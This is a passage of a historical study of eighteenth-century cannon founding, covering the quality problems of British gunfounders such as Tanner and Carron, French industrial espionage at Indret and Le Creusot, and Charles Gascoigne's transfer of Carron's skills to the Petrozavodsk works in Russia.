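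Carron also found a gun that was easier to make, the carronade, which it first sold in December 1778. It was short and thin-walled, and a lighter casting was more likely to come out sound. In May 1779 the king ordered the Board to try Carron's guns again, and the trial went well. Even so, Brown finds that the Board would take only carronades until the wars with revolutionary France. It did not ask Carron for long guns again until 1796.

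### David Tanner's guns

David Tanner applied to the Board in June 1779, the month Wilkinson lost his patent. He worked several foundries in South Wales and most likely cast his guns at Tintern. He asked for a contract to supply 200 tons of guns, none larger than eighteen-pounders, within about a year and on the same terms as other contractors. The Board ordered 100 tons as a trial.

His first six guns all failed proof in September 1780. All nine passed in December, but thirteen were refused in January and February, and eight out of nine were accepted in April. In June 1781 one gun burst and another had a "bad and rotten" trunnion, one of the two stubs that hold the barrel on its carriage. The Verbruggens examined the burst gun and found the metal full of dirt where it had given way. In August he sent 35 guns. Four burst and two more broke, and the Board condemned the whole batch.

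Tanner protested that the Board should not condemn all his guns because some had burst. It agreed to take ten that had survived a more severe test, and said it would test the others in the same way if he paid. He accepted, then sent his brother to withdraw because of the expense. That December the Admiralty passed on a captain's report that one of Tanner's guns had burst during a fight with two Dutch privateers.

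Brown took the following figures for 1780 and 1781 from the Woolwich proof books. Wilkinson sold through agents, partly to hide how many guns he was casting, so his guns appear in two rows.

| Founder | Guns offered | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Matthews | 1,623 | 77 | 5% |
| Walkers of Masborough | 1,417 | 70 | 5% |
| Anthony Bacon | 867 | 126 | 15% |
| John Wilkinson, through the Harrisons | 865 | 83 | 10% |
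| John Wilkinson, through George Knott | 169 | 1 | 1% |
| John Cookson | 553 | 85 | 15% |
| David Tanner | 112 | 95 | 85% |

Tanner seemed to improve, but some of the improvement was probably better hiding of defects. In October 1782 eleven of his seventeen 24-pounders passed. The following July Major Thomas Blomefield, the inspector of artillery, had one of Tanner's 24-pounders cut apart and found five iron screws that somebody had put in to hide defects. Inspectors later found concealed defects in fourteen guns that the Board had already accepted, nine of them 24-pounders.

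In 1787 Tanner's agent, Richard Crawshay, persuaded the Board to proof-test fifty more guns by assuring it that they were made of better metal. Seventeen failed, three more appeared to have screws in them, and the Board rejected all fifty. Crawshay called this "rather severe" and shipped the rejected guns to Istanbul. Tanner had cast them several years earlier, so their failure doesn't show what he could do by 1787. In all, the Board accepted 71 of Tanner's guns.

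### Iron, money or stricter tests?

Poor iron is the explanation with the best physical evidence, since the Verbruggens found bad metal in both Carron's guns and Tanner's. Wilkinson's guns did well even though his iron came from coke furnaces, which counts against Rose Fuller's view that coke was to blame. The quality of the iron depended on how a founder chose his ore and cleaned the metal, and he had to learn to do both.

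Carron did learn how to mix its ores. *Early Accounts of Visitors to Carron relating to the production of cannon* (Bailey, 2019) reprints a description by the French geologist Faujas de Saint-Fond, who in 1784 watched workmen weigh the ores into equal baskets and charge the furnaces by a clock. In 1845 a local minister, John Bonar, called the mixture of ores and the composition of the metal "the only secret worth knowing". The "poor iron" explanation therefore mostly amounts to saying that Carron lacked the skill to make better iron, although it also needed better ore than it had nearby.

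Cost-cutting is a more plausible excuse for Carron than for Tanner. In 1764 Carron offered the Board guns at £14 a ton, although it expected to lose money even at £16. At that price, it had good reason to send in doubtful castings and hope they would pass. The Falkirk account also suggests that the manager knew about the faults but did not have his partners' support. Tanner had asked for the same terms as everyone else, and many founders made good guns on those terms. The Board paid him late, sometimes by years, but it paid everyone late. Tanner was probably dishonest as well as short of money, but he would not have needed screws if his castings had been sound.

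The standards for proof did change. In August 1773 Fuller complained that proof was much stricter than it used to be and followed no rules that the founders knew, so they could not pick out their own bad guns before paying to ship them to Woolwich. The Board later added the water test, which founders resented, and Blomefield tightened proof further. We therefore can't safely compare Carron's failure rate in 1767 with Tanner's in 1781. But stricter proof does not explain why guns burst at sea, or the differences between founders in 1780 and 1781, when they all faced the same inspectors. Matthews and the Walkers had a smaller share of their guns refused than the Sussex founder in Blackman's accounts did in 1727, when proof was presumably easier.

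Those two firms are also the best evidence that a founder could learn quickly. According to Brown, the American war forced the Board to rely on companies new to gunfounding and to a new technology, though she does not say when each of them cast its first gun. Within five years of the solid-only rule, Matthews and the Walkers were sending in some 3,000 guns over two years, of which about one in twenty were refused. Tanner never succeeded, and Carron took eighteen years to get from its first gun to a successful trial and another seventeen to win back orders for long guns. By then, the Board's distrust was probably a bigger obstacle for Carron than the quality of its guns.

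British founders did guard some of their methods from one another. Wilkinson held his patent for five years, and Carron began admitting visitors only by ticket in 1772 and later refused to let them see the boring. But secrecy doesn't explain Carron's early failures. Within about three years of opening, it had measurements from working guns, copies of English machines and moulders trained in Sussex, yet its guns were still bursting more than ten years later.

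## What did French espionage obtain, and what did it produce?

Carron could hire moulders in Sussex and send men to look round English foundries. French gunmakers wanted the same knowledge, but they had to get it from a country often at war with their own. From the 1760s the French state did much of this work for them. It paid for an engineer's tours of foreign ironworks, put an Englishman in charge of a new gun foundry near Nantes, and helped to build coke furnaces in Burgundy to supply the foundry with iron.

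### The Bureau of Commerce and the navy

The Bureau of Commerce, a royal office that supervised trade and industry, ran the wider French espionage programme. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (1998) traces the programme's history from 1710 to 1800. Its agents focused overwhelmingly on Britain. By the mid-1700s, officials who heard of a British invention usually tried to acquire it secretly before considering developing their own version.

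Some agents were engineers who travelled at the king's expense and reported on what they saw. Others bribed British manufacturers and workmen to move to France. The state could also reward an immigrant with an exclusive privilege, a kind of monopoly on making his product, but this was not guaranteed. *British-French Technology Transfer from the Revolution to Louis Philippe (1791–1844)* (Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta, 2023) describes how the Bureau examined each request, with help from the Academy of Sciences or guild craftsmen, to judge whether the invention would be useful to the state. The Bureau had a great deal of discretion in deciding.

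One of the Bureau's most effective agents, John Holker, was himself an immigrant, a cloth finisher from Manchester. He was a Jacobite, a supporter of the exiled Stuart kings, and settled in France after the failed rising of 1745. Trudaine de Montigny, who doubted that crafts could be learned from writing, was among the officials who directed the spying, so they evidently did not expect documents to be enough.

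Naval guns came under a different ministry. The navy bought them and closely supervised how founders made them, so anyone who came home with a better method had to convince the minister and his officers before he could cast anything.

### Jars and the first coke iron

French ironmasters burned charcoal, and wood was becoming scarce and expensive while the navy needed more iron for cannon and shot. Gabriel Jars, a royal engineer, toured mines and ironworks in Britain and elsewhere in Europe during the 1760s to learn how to smelt with coal. In 1769, at the Wendel family's ironworks in Hayange, Lorraine, he ran a blast furnace without charcoal for the first time, according to Griveau (2005), in *On the beginnings of the Industrial Revolution in France at Le Creusot*.

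This is a better result than one would expect from the case for tacit knowledge. Jars was a trained observer who had seen furnaces at work, and he seems to have managed without an English furnaceman. But Griveau mentions no guns cast from the Hayange iron, and France's next important coke iron came sixteen years later, at Le Creusot. A plaque put up there in 1782 still called the works the first of its kind in the country.

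Jars had shown that coke smelting was possible in France, but not that French works could make good iron every week at a price customers would pay. Griveau argues that the new methods needed very large works, unlike France's small, scattered charcoal forges, and that building such works required a lot of capital and the support of the crown. If so, a lack of money and organisation explains much of the delay. A lack of skill may explain the rest, but we can't tell from one successful trial how much French furnacemen still had to learn.

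### Marchant de la Houlière finds a partner

The next important traveller was Marchant de la Houlière, a semi-retired brigadier with an interest in metallurgy. According to *William Wilkinson and the casting of guns for the French navy, 1774-1795* (Bonnet, 2013), he went to Britain in 1774 to look for ways of refining cast iron with coal. At John Wilkinson's works at Broseley in Shropshire, he saw the air furnace and how remelting toughened the iron.

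Marchant could presumably have gone home and drawn the furnace, but he decided that France needed a man who already knew how to run one. He wanted John Wilkinson, who would not come, so he settled for John's younger brother and associate, William. Together they planned a foundry that would melt down the navy's old cannon and cast new ones from the metal. This was a clever way to start, because France already had the old guns, and the foundry could leave coke smelting for later and use only the part of the British process that Marchant had seen.

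Griveau finds it paradoxical that a British firm lent an expert to a country whose success would threaten its own trade. The Wilkinsons may have thought that the French would be good customers, and John did later sell them large castings. France obtained its main gunfounding secrets through a contract, though a spying trip had led to it.

Naval officers did everything they could to make the project fail, according to Naegel (2009), in *Une machine à vapeur pour la forerie de canons d’Indret*. English guns depended on coke iron and on a second melting before casting, both unfamiliar in France, where founders preferred charcoal iron. The navy minister, Antoine de Sartine, went ahead only after a series of comparative trials, in which founders mixed old iron with new, cast a few guns and proof-tested them. Naegel does not give the results, but they must have satisfied Sartine.

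### Indret

William Wilkinson arrived at Indret, then an island in the Loire below Nantes, on 9 June 1777. The island was hard to reach, which made it a discreet place for an arsenal, but he had to set up a foundry, a boring mill and a source of power from nothing. The plan was to fill a reservoir at high tide and use the water to turn the drills at low tide.

The work fell behind, which Naegel blames on personal quarrels and technical disagreements. The navy's commissioners in Nantes tried to settle these, with mixed success. In June 1778 Jean Rodolphe Perronet, an engineer sent by the minister, reported that the tidal mill should be ready by the end of October and would bore for ten or twelve hours a day. Meanwhile Sartine reluctantly allowed a temporary mill turned by horses.

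In August, fourteen months after Wilkinson's arrival, the commissioner watched workmen cast and bore Indret's first gun and was satisfied with both operations. Britain and France had been at war since July, so Wilkinson, an Englishman, was making guns for the French navy while his brother supplied the Board of Ordnance. But the first gun was only a six-pounder, the smallest size, and like Carron's first gun it proved little about the larger ones.

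Regular work began early in 1779, and Sartine soon feared that Wilkinson would go home before handing over all his secrets. On the advice of Gribeauval, the artillery reformer, Sartine sent Ignace de Wendel to spy on Wilkinson. Wendel was an artillery officer and ironmaster whose family owned the works at Hayange. He carried only a letter of recommendation, so that he could ask questions without making Wilkinson suspicious.

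A new agreement in May 1779 also raised Wilkinson's salary from 12,000 livres a year to 50,000. At 24 livres to the pound, the raise was from £500 to more than £2,000, about twenty times what Carron had promised its teacher of cannon boring. The furnaces and boring machines were already in place. Sartine must have believed that Wilkinson knew much that an intelligent visitor could not learn by looking at them, although Wilkinson was also in an excellent position to bargain.

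Neither Naegel nor Griveau gives proof figures for the guns made at Indret, so we can't compare Indret's failure rate with the British rates. Griveau says only that the navy judged the results of 1779 "insufficient", which could mean too few guns or too many bad ones. Wendel concluded that Indret would not have first-class iron until somebody built blast furnaces to smelt ore with coke, which suggests that the metal was at fault.

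Wendel's diagnosis makes sense, because even an air furnace needed good iron. In Shropshire the Wilkinsons could use pig iron smelted with coke nearby. William brought his skill to Indret, but there he had to work with worn-out cannon and whatever iron French furnaces could supply. Still, Wendel had a stake in the diagnosis, since he was about to ask to manage Indret himself, with the right to do private business there as well as the navy's.

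### Le Creusot

Wendel took over Indret around the end of 1780. In March 1781, Wilkinson proposed an English-style ironworks at Le Creusot, a hamlet near Montcenis in Burgundy. The hamlet had a working coal mine, and there was iron ore in the district. Three companies had tried to make iron there since 1775 without much success. Wilkinson agreed to spend three years drawing up the plans, installing the equipment and training the workers. Griveau puts Wilkinson's salary at 72,000 livres a year, of which the king paid a third.

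Broseley Local History Society's *Journal No. 23* (2001) prints a translation of the list of requirements that Wilkinson drew up on 16 October 1781. It is about as close as one can get to a written recipe for a British ironworks, and most of it concerns things that he needed to have at hand before anybody could smelt iron:

- He asked for ten gangs of three men to open up the ore at one site over the winter, and another nine men at a second. French miners seldom propped up their workings with timber, so he wanted to bring in people from Flanders, Liège or England who did.
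- The furnaces, boilers and chimneys would take at least a million bricks. He specified their size, and explained that the clay had to lie out in the frost and rain first or the bricks would crack. This too called for an experienced man.
- He needed about 5,000 cubic feet of seasoned timber, including beams 27 feet long to take the force of the steam engines.
- Iron lintels for the furnaces had to be much stronger than French ones, which often broke and ruined the furnace. He proposed to cast his own in a temporary air furnace, from 250,000 pounds of old cannon shipped up the Rhône from Toulon.
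- Twenty trucks would carry the coal on rails, because rough handling broke it up and the process worked best with large pieces. Wheels already made at Indret could serve as patterns.

A competent French engineer could have carried out much of this without Wilkinson, and one of them, Pierre Toufaire, countersigned the list. But Wilkinson reserved some decisions for himself. He would pick out another 150,000 pounds of iron from the local forges in person, and he would decide how to work the untried ore after he had seen the pits. He did not yet know how the local coal would behave, so he wanted to test it by coking 100,000 pounds. Even Wilkinson had to relearn part of his trade in a new place. He also advised the managers to secure supplies of forge slag, which English ironmasters had found useful in the furnace, before its owners learned its use and raised the price.

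The works poured its first coke iron at the end of 1785, four years after he wrote the list. By then Wilkinson had probably gone. He had spent only nine or ten months at Montcenis, and Griveau thinks he stopped working there closer to 1783 than 1785. The journal of the first firing, signed by Wendel and several others, does not mention him. The French had learnt enough to start a coke furnace without their English adviser, though they had his plans, and his contract had obliged him to train the men. They also depended on British equipment, as John Wilkinson was still supplying cylinders for the steam engines at Le Creusot in 1785.

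The French had trouble running the furnaces well. In May 1787 William Wilkinson wrote from Birmingham to Martin, an innkeeper who managed a furnace for Wendel's company, and reported what the steam-engine makers Matthew Boulton and James Watt had told him about their visit to Le Creusot. Watt had found the blowing engine badly maintained, with valves that worked poorly, and part of the furnace so badly put together that he doubted it would ever work. The furnace linings were also burning away. This did not surprise Wilkinson, who said it would continue until the French learnt to smelt the ore with a suitable mixture, for which the district had plenty of material. If he was right, the French had built a furnace to the British design without knowing the right mixture to smelt in it.

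Wilkinson was a biased witness because he had fallen out with Wendel, praised his own constructions, and was now a competitor. His letters, written about twelve years after Marchant's visit, also asked Martin for details of the coking method, the machines, the fuel consumption and every new process. Griveau compares the letters to industrial espionage. But Watt's observations on the engine are specific, and he had no obvious reason to invent them.

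Money was at least as serious a problem as the skill of the furnacemen. Le Creusot depended on financiers close to the government, and it lost them in the first months of 1787. The finance minister, Calonne, fell from power, the navy's treasurer resigned and went to prison, and the war treasurer went bankrupt soon afterwards. A trade treaty signed in 1786 had also exposed French ironmasters to more British competition. From October 1787 to October 1788 the works ran at only half capacity, because one of its largest customers was in difficulties and the company could not pay its contractors.

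### Guns waiting for the drill

Le Creusot did supply Indret with the good iron it had lacked, but the foundry was then short of power. Naegel describes it as able to cast far more guns than it could bore, so unbored guns piled up. The tidal mill had never driven more than four drills at a time, and from 1785 it could not drive even four because its reservoir was silting up. The horse mill could drive only six.

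The answer was a steam engine, which France obtained differently from its gunfounding. Jacques Constantin Périer, a Paris engineer, had gone to England to find pumps for the city's water supply. In February 1779, after hard bargaining in London, Boulton and Watt agreed to sell him the plans and essential parts for one of Watt's engines. Périer even turned away Vickers, a mechanic who specialized in this kind of work and had come to Honfleur. He had the engine running by August 1781. François Simon Jary, who owned a coal mine near Nantes, had got his own engine running three months earlier, with written advice from Watt.

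Périer then began to build copies in his own workshops. Boulton and Watt had obtained a French privilege in 1778, but it depended on a comparative trial in front of academicians that never took place, so they could not stop him, and he paid them no licence fees. At first he probably still had to buy the large cylinders from John Wilkinson, who had the machine to bore them.

Périer's company proposed an engine for Indret in March 1786, and the navy accepted it in November 1788. It drove perhaps seven drills, more than the tidal mill or the horses could. Naegel notes that Périer's copies were always one improvement behind Watt. The Indret engine was single-acting (steam pushed the piston in only one direction), although Watt had developed a double-acting engine in 1783. Périer learnt about the double-acting engine only in 1789, after sending the Spanish engineer Augustin de Bétancourt to England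 to spy.

The French thus got further with steam engines, using plans, parts and letters, than anyone had got with iron guns using drawings alone. Périer had the first engine to copy, and he could watch it run and correct what went wrong. The owner of an iron gun could learn far less from it. But Périer's method kept him behind Watt, because he could copy only what Watt had finished and had to send someone back to England when Watt changed it.

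Coke smelting itself hardly spread in France. *Négociants en fers et forges à l'anglaise* (2008), a history of French iron merchants and English-style forges, finds that ironmasters made only limited use of coal, mostly close to the coalfields. It also reports that from about 1814, half a century after Jars, a new wave of engineers, some of them working for the state, went to Britain to look at ironmaking there.

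### Did the spying pay off elsewhere?

Guns were a small and difficult part of the French programme. The broadest estimate of what the programme achieved is in *You Only Weave Twice* (Caprettini, 2026), a discussion paper on espionage promoted by the Bureau of Commerce between 1730 and 1800. Caprettini compiled a list of French espionage activity and compared it with industrial surveys from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, industrial censuses from the nineteenth, and the full list of early French patents. He finds that the spying had large, positive and lasting effects on industrial activity and innovation. The abstract gives no figures for these effects.

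The Bureau did not choose its targets at random, which makes the effect of its spying hard to isolate. If it sent English weavers to a town that was already good at weaving, the town might have prospered without them. In *You Only Weave Twice* (2025), a seminar version of the study, Caprettini gives each industry in each department, the French unit of local government, its own baseline, so that a lasting local advantage does not count as a gain from spying. He also uses failed attempts as a check. If the Bureau had simply chosen industries that were going to do well anyway, the ones it tried and failed to help should have done well too. He reports that his results make this explanation unlikely.

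Comparing successful and failed attempts is a good check, but Indret and Le Creusot illustrate a weakness in it. Some attempts probably failed because the place had the wrong coal, no capital or a bad manager. Those faults would have held back local industry for decades, whether or not a spy had succeeded. If so, the comparison would give the spying too much credit.

The seminar version measures industry in 1840–60, more than half a century after most of the spying. A project could therefore have looked like a failure to the people who paid for it and still helped its district in the long run. But the estimate covers many industries together, so it doesn't show whether espionage improved French guns.

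Both abstracts describe a programme of bribing British entrepreneurs and inventors to leave England and bring their expertise to France. Neither reports a separate effect for drawings, models or machines, so they leave open whether France gained more from stolen documents or from people. The most natural reading is that France benefited from recruiting people, and that any papers and equipment that came with them contributed an unknown amount.

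Patents give a more direct view of the role of British people. Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta studied all 12,575 patents granted in France from 1791 to 1844. Under the law of 1791, an applicant had to choose at the start whether to pay for five, ten or fifteen years of protection, at 300, 800 or 1,500 francs. Nuvolari and colleagues reasoned that an inventor would pay for fifteen years only if he expected the invention to be valuable. Their preferred measure of value is how long a patent actually stayed in force, which also accounts for patents withdrawn early. The averages below are theirs, with days converted into years.

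| Residence of patentee | Patents | Average life | Share lasting over 4,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 11,146 | 7.0 years | 15% |
| Great Britain | 1,095 | 10.5 years | 39% |
| Other countries | 332 | 8.9 years | 29% |

British residents made up most of the foreign patentees, but they accounted for only two of the 916 patents from 1791 to 1815, when Britain and France were mostly at war. Nearly all their other patents came after the fighting stopped, so the patents reflect a later and mostly more open trade in technology than the one the Bureau had run. Many of the British patentees moved to France and set up companies there.

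Longer patent terms do not prove that British inventions were better on average. Filing abroad took money and trouble, so British inventors may have done it only for their best ideas. A patent's term also reflects what its inventor hoped to earn, and he could be wrong. But Nuvolari and colleagues also found higher-quality patents among French inventors with personal connections to British ones, which the difficulty and expense of filing from abroad cannot explain. These Frenchmen may have learnt something from the people they knew, or they may have been abler or richer to begin with and made the connections for that reason.

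## What did Russia gain when Carron's manager brought his workmen?

France had relied mainly on one hired expert for its gun foundry at Indret. In 1786 Russia hired Charles Gascoigne, the manager of the Carron Company, and about a dozen of his craftsmen. They went to the Alexandrovsky works, a state gun foundry at Petrozavodsk on Lake Onega. One of the Scots later sent home figures for the guns they made, so Russia's gain is easier to measure than France's.

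### A foundry that had lost its skill

Russians had already made serviceable iron guns at Petrozavodsk under Peter the Great. Алексеев (Alekseev, 2021) surveys what Russian historians have written about the district's ironworks in *Олонецкие горные заводы как центр военного производства в отечественной историографии*. They credit an early manager, Georg Wilhelm de Gennin, with finding a better mixture of ores for gun iron and building a water-driven boring machine that needed fewer men. He left for the Urals in 1722, and military orders dwindled after the war with Sweden ended. When officials tried to revive gun-casting about forty years later, in the 1760s, they failed because the works had lost its experienced people.

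The government built the Alexandrovsky works at Petrozavodsk in 1773 and 1774 under a mining official, A. S. Yartsov, who got it running. It had furnaces, fuel, ore and a Russian engineer for more than a decade before the Scots arrived, but it could not supply the navy with reliable guns. Some Soviet historians blamed officials who admired foreigners and neglected Russian talent. A more recent historian, A. M. Pashkov, thinks the guns were poor because Yartsov had no experience with the local lake ore and Russia was technically behind.

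### Guns first, then drawings

Russia's dealings with Carron began in 1773, through Sir Charles Knowles, a British admiral serving in the Russian navy. He ordered cannon, and a steam engine to drain the dry docks at Kronstadt, the naval base outside St Petersburg. Carron sent the engine in 1774 with a team of smiths, masons and carpenters to install it and teach Russians to run it. According to Bailey, the chief engineer and one of the blacksmiths stayed in Russia for good.

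Knowles's successor was Samuel Greig, a Scot who had risen to admiral in Russian service. In 1782 Catherine the Great appointed him to oversee the Alexandrovsky works and find a way to improve its guns. Bara's *A Loose Cannon* describes Russian mechanics going to Britain to consult experts on cannon-making and visit the most advanced works, including Carron and Matthew Boulton's Soho works in Birmingham. It does not report what they learnt there, but Greig still wanted British specialists to come to Russia.

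Meanwhile Greig bought finished guns from Carron. He ordered 432 cannon of a new light design in 1784, and smaller orders brought the total to 527 by 1786. He then asked for parts for blast furnaces, later for patterns, and finally for plans and written instructions for casting and boring cannon. By early 1786 Gascoigne had sent Russia nearly everything about gun-making that could be shipped as cargo.

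### Why Gascoigne left

Greig also wanted Gascoigne himself. His recruiters were Adam Armstrong, who had tutored Greig's children; Mikhail Stepanov, an Admiralty secretary studying at Edinburgh University; and Semyon Vorontsov, the Russian ambassador in London. *История создания памятника К. Гаскойну в Петрозаводске* (Гольденберг [Goldenberg], 2022) calls the recruitment a special operation that took five years. Goldenberg, a museum director, campaigned for a monument to Gascoigne and tends to make the story grander, but his figure roughly fits Greig's appointment in 1782.

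Gascoigne had good reasons to listen. Falkirk Local History Society's *Charles Gascoigne* says that a business he managed at Carronshore, the company's harbour, collapsed in 1772 with large debts, allegedly through his mismanagement. He later went bankrupt. His creditors took his estates, which went up for sale in October 1783. They also had him arrested once in London, and after that he visited England in secret. Some of his partners at Carron had also begun to question his dealings on the company's behalf.

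Sending plans and patterns abroad had broken British law, and early in 1786 the Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, called Gascoigne in. He pleaded ignorance, offered information against himself, and received a pardon. That April the company let him go to Russia for the summer and take whatever machinery it could legally export.

Gascoigne sailed in May on the *Empress of all the Russias* with twelve craftsmen. He had chosen them from most stages of cannon-making, and they included a metallurgist, two masters of cannon-boring, a master of cannon-turning and a model-maker.

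Gascoigne did not come back that autumn, giving the ice as his excuse, and negotiated a salary instead. By 1789 he was paid £2,500 a year, somewhat more than William Wilkinson had received at Indret, while Gascoigne's replacement at Carron earned £700. The Russians also promised him half of any savings he made on production costs, so he earned more when fewer guns failed. Tsar Paul later gave him serfs. Bailey and Bara put the number at two thousand, but Russkii Biograficheskii Slovar's *Charles Gascoigne, Scottish director of ironworks in Russia* (1910) gives "more than 200".

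The *Empress* went back to Carron for more men. This time the authorities found the workmen on board, brought them ashore and jailed them, as the Edinburgh Evening Courant reported on 9 September 1786. The newspaper also reported that a ship loaded with fire-clay bricks had sailed for Russia or was about to. The authorities soon freed the workmen but held the man who had recruited them. Prosecutors charged the ship's captain, Andrew Strathearn, and two others with enticing artificers abroad. The court outlawed all three when they failed to appear.

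The arrests made recruiting harder but did not end it. Barlow, a furnaceman, secretly left Carron and became Gascoigne's principal furnaceman. Chekmarev (2021), in *Urban Planning, Architectural and Landscape Gardening Activities of Charles Gascoigne in Russia*, counts a later group of 23 "English artists", most of them Gascoigne's fellow countrymen. But Gascoigne complained to Greig that people in Scotland were watching so closely that he could not get some workers and instruments he badly needed. He asked Greig to have the empress order more guns from Carron, hoping to calm the anger there. He also still needed the company's machinery and did not want to take away its Russian trade before his own foundry could make guns regularly.

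### The figures in James Baird's letter

Charles Baird, aged nineteen, was in Gascoigne's first party. His brother James followed in October 1787 and took over the boring. In May 1790 James wrote the engineer John Rennie in London a long letter, which Bailey prints in full.

According to Baird, in August 1786 the works could send only about one gun a week for proof testing. Few passed, and half of those that did were so full of holes they were unfit for service. From 1 July 1789 to 1 January 1790, the works bored 260 large naval guns (18-, 30- and 36-pounders), and all but seven passed.

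| | August 1786 | July to December 1789 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns per week | about 1 | 10 |
| Guns in half a year | about 26 | 260 |
| Failed proof | most | 7 (2.7%) |
| Passed proof | "few" | 253 |

Output therefore rose about tenfold. The number of usable guns rose much more, though Baird did not say how many he meant by "few". Even if half of the early guns passed, which is a generous assumption, half of those were unfit. That leaves six or seven usable guns in six months, compared with 253 in the second half of 1789, an almost fortyfold increase, or more if fewer than half had passed. Baird added that the works bored more than 200 guns in the first two months of 1790, but he gave no proof results for them.

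The first column counts guns sent to proof and the second counts guns bored. Neither includes castings that the founders threw away before boring. This difference in definition might explain a few guns a week at most, since the old mill had only four carriages for holding guns and the works was in very bad order.

Baird was proudest of the boring. All but four of the guns, each more than nine feet long, were straight enough to take a three-foot iron cylinder only slightly narrower than the bore. None had a serious defect inside. He recalled that people at Carron had considered it normal to spoil one gun in ten.

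These results came within about three years of Gascoigne's arrival, whereas Carron took eighteen years to get from its first gun to a successful trial. Gascoigne and his men had already made many of their mistakes in Scotland, at the expense of Carron and the Board of Ordnance.

### Do Russian records agree?

Baird is an imperfect witness. He arrived fourteen months after August 1786, so his account of the old foundry came from other people, probably his brother and Gascoigne. He was also enthusiastic about boring, which he called his "Hobby Horse", and he was about to ask Rennie to recommend another brother to English ironmasters, so he had good reason to sound successful. But Russian historians also describe the guns made before Gascoigne as inadequate, though Alekseev quotes no reject rate for those years.

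Two historians put the share of guns rejected in the years under Gascoigne at 4 per cent, while Ya. A. Balagurov put the average at 15 per cent, and more recent historians follow him. A mining official named German published the first detailed description of the works in 1803. He had access to the factory's papers and listed its production, but left out the rejects. Gascoigne was then at the height of his influence, and Alekseev does not consider the book impartial.

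If the 15 per cent failure rate is right for 1789, 39 of Baird's 260 guns should have failed, not seven. But Balagurov's figure is an average over Gascoigne's whole time there, and Baird may have picked a good half-year. The type of gun might matter too, since all of Baird's were large. According to an official account cited by Alekseev, large guns came to make up more than 40 per cent of production and failed less often than the average.

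The main result holds even if 15 per cent of the guns were rejected, because the works would still have made 221 good ones in those six months, over thirty times the generous estimate for 1786. Baird's suggestion that Petrozavodsk had overtaken British practice is much less secure, because it depends on the failure rate. At 2.7 per cent, the works would have done better than most of the founders who supplied Woolwich in 1780 and 1781, but at 15 per cent it would have matched Anthony Bacon and John Cookson. Both comparisons also assume that Russian proof was as severe as British proof.

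Skill at casting guns evidently did not make every other kind of casting easy for the works. In 1790 it was making parts for a steam engine to drain the Voitsky gold mine. George Sherriff, a Carron man who had spent two years with Boulton and Watt, supervised the work and assembled the engine at the mine. The engine started on 19 July 1791 and broke down the next day. The castings had faults, and Sherriff could keep it running only intermittently.

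### Men, machines or money?

Gascoigne's plans left Scotland between the second half of 1784 and early 1786, before he went himself, and the Petrozavodsk foundry was still failing in August 1786. This does not show that drawings were useless without people, because neither Bailey nor Bara reports when the plans reached Petrozavodsk or whether anybody there tried to follow them. The Russians may have been waiting for Gascoigne. Nobody could have tried the plans at Konchezero, the smaller ironworks nearby that he also took over, because a visitor in July 1785 found that it had been idle for four years.

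The foundry itself was also rebuilt in these years. In February 1787 Greig told Count Bezborodko, one of Catherine's chief ministers, that he and Gascoigne had studied it carefully and that the crown would do better to rebuild it completely, because small repairs would be a continual expense and yield too few guns to justify it. The crown agreed. Chekmarev dates the main rebuilding from the autumn of 1786 to 1789, so Baird's good half-year began just as the new plant was coming into full use.

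The works that Gascoigne found had four blast furnaces with wooden bellows, and a boring mill with a small water wheel for each of its four carriages. By May 1790 the works had four blast furnaces that could all run from either of two blowing machines, seven air furnaces for guns, and ten boring machines driven by a single wheel. From 1788 workers moved the guns from the casting floor to the drills in hand trucks on iron rails. Baird lists no air furnaces among the original equipment, so the new ones probably improved the metal as well as increasing output.

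Gascoigne also imported materials he knew, including British coal, clay and hearthstone, and Pashkov thinks this was an important reason for the better guns. The coal was presumably for the air furnaces, because Baird wrote that the blast furnaces burned only charcoal. Gascoigne's changes in management may have helped too. He divided the factory into separate shops, simplified the accounts and paid craftsmen by the piece. Piece rates could have raised output without anyone becoming more skilled, though they would not have made the guns less likely to burst.

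A good Russian engineer with the same money and Carron's drawings could probably have achieved part of this. Two designers already in Russia, an architect from Archangel and a mechanic from Tver, helped Gascoigne plan the buildings. Baird's new boring mill used a large iron axle from Carron, but the works cast most of the toothed wheels itself.

But some of the improvement could not have come from Carron's drawings, because Carron did not yet do things that way. The men had plans for their own methods and had to work out how to change them. By February 1788, four months after Baird started, the first of his machines had bored a 30-pounder about as accurately as British founders usually did. He kept altering the carriages, bars and cutters until the bores came out straighter. The furnaces needed similar judgement, because Carron smelted with coke. At Petrozavodsk, Gascoigne had to rebuild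 a blast furnace to the proportions that English founders used for charcoal, and his men had to make gun iron from lake ore that had troubled Yartsov.

The workmen were therefore probably responsible for much of the gain in quality. The crown's money and the new plant explain much of the gain in quantity. No one tried the workmen and the plant separately, so we can't use the figures to divide the credit more exactly.

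### Could Russians run the works alone?

Gascoigne expected Russians to do most of the labour, though he found the first ones unreliable. At the branch foundry he opened in Kronstadt in 1790, ten English founders worked with 190 serfs. Teaching must have been slow at first, since he never learned Russian and relied on Armstrong to translate. The Russian Biographical Dictionary of 1910 nevertheless credits him with training many experienced mining officials. Goldenberg quotes the historian Elena Tarakanova, who says a period of training at the works became almost obligatory for any Russian mechanic. Some of the skill also left the works with the Scots. Charles Baird set up his own engineering business in St Petersburg in 1792 and ran it with serfs, some of whom became extremely skilled in ornamental metalwork.

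Gascoigne died in 1806. Armstrong took over the works in 1807, the year Russia broke off relations with Britain, and had to find substitutes for British supplies. He did so while also shifting production towards guns for the army, and an early historian of the works thought he improved on what Gascoigne had left. The works evidently no longer needed British coal and clay, though it still had a British director.

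Bara traces the later directors through Russian guns that British troops captured at Sevastopol in the Crimean War and sent to Canada as trophies. The works cast these guns between 1799 and 1845, first under Gascoigne and Armstrong. Alexander Foullon, a French manufacturer's son who had entered state service under Gascoigne, succeeded Armstrong in 1818, and Butenev, a Russian, succeeded Foullon. By 1845 at the latest, a Russian was in charge of making these guns. Bara does not say when the last British craftsman left the foundry, which would be a better test of whether Russians could do without British craftsmen.

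The factory outlasted its foreign founders by decades. Voennaya Entsiklopediya's *The Aleksandrovsk Works; A Russian Armaments Factory* (1911) estimates that it cast about 40,000 guns in the century before the war with Turkey in 1877, an average of 400 a year. The foundry gave Russia far more than the 527 imported guns could have.

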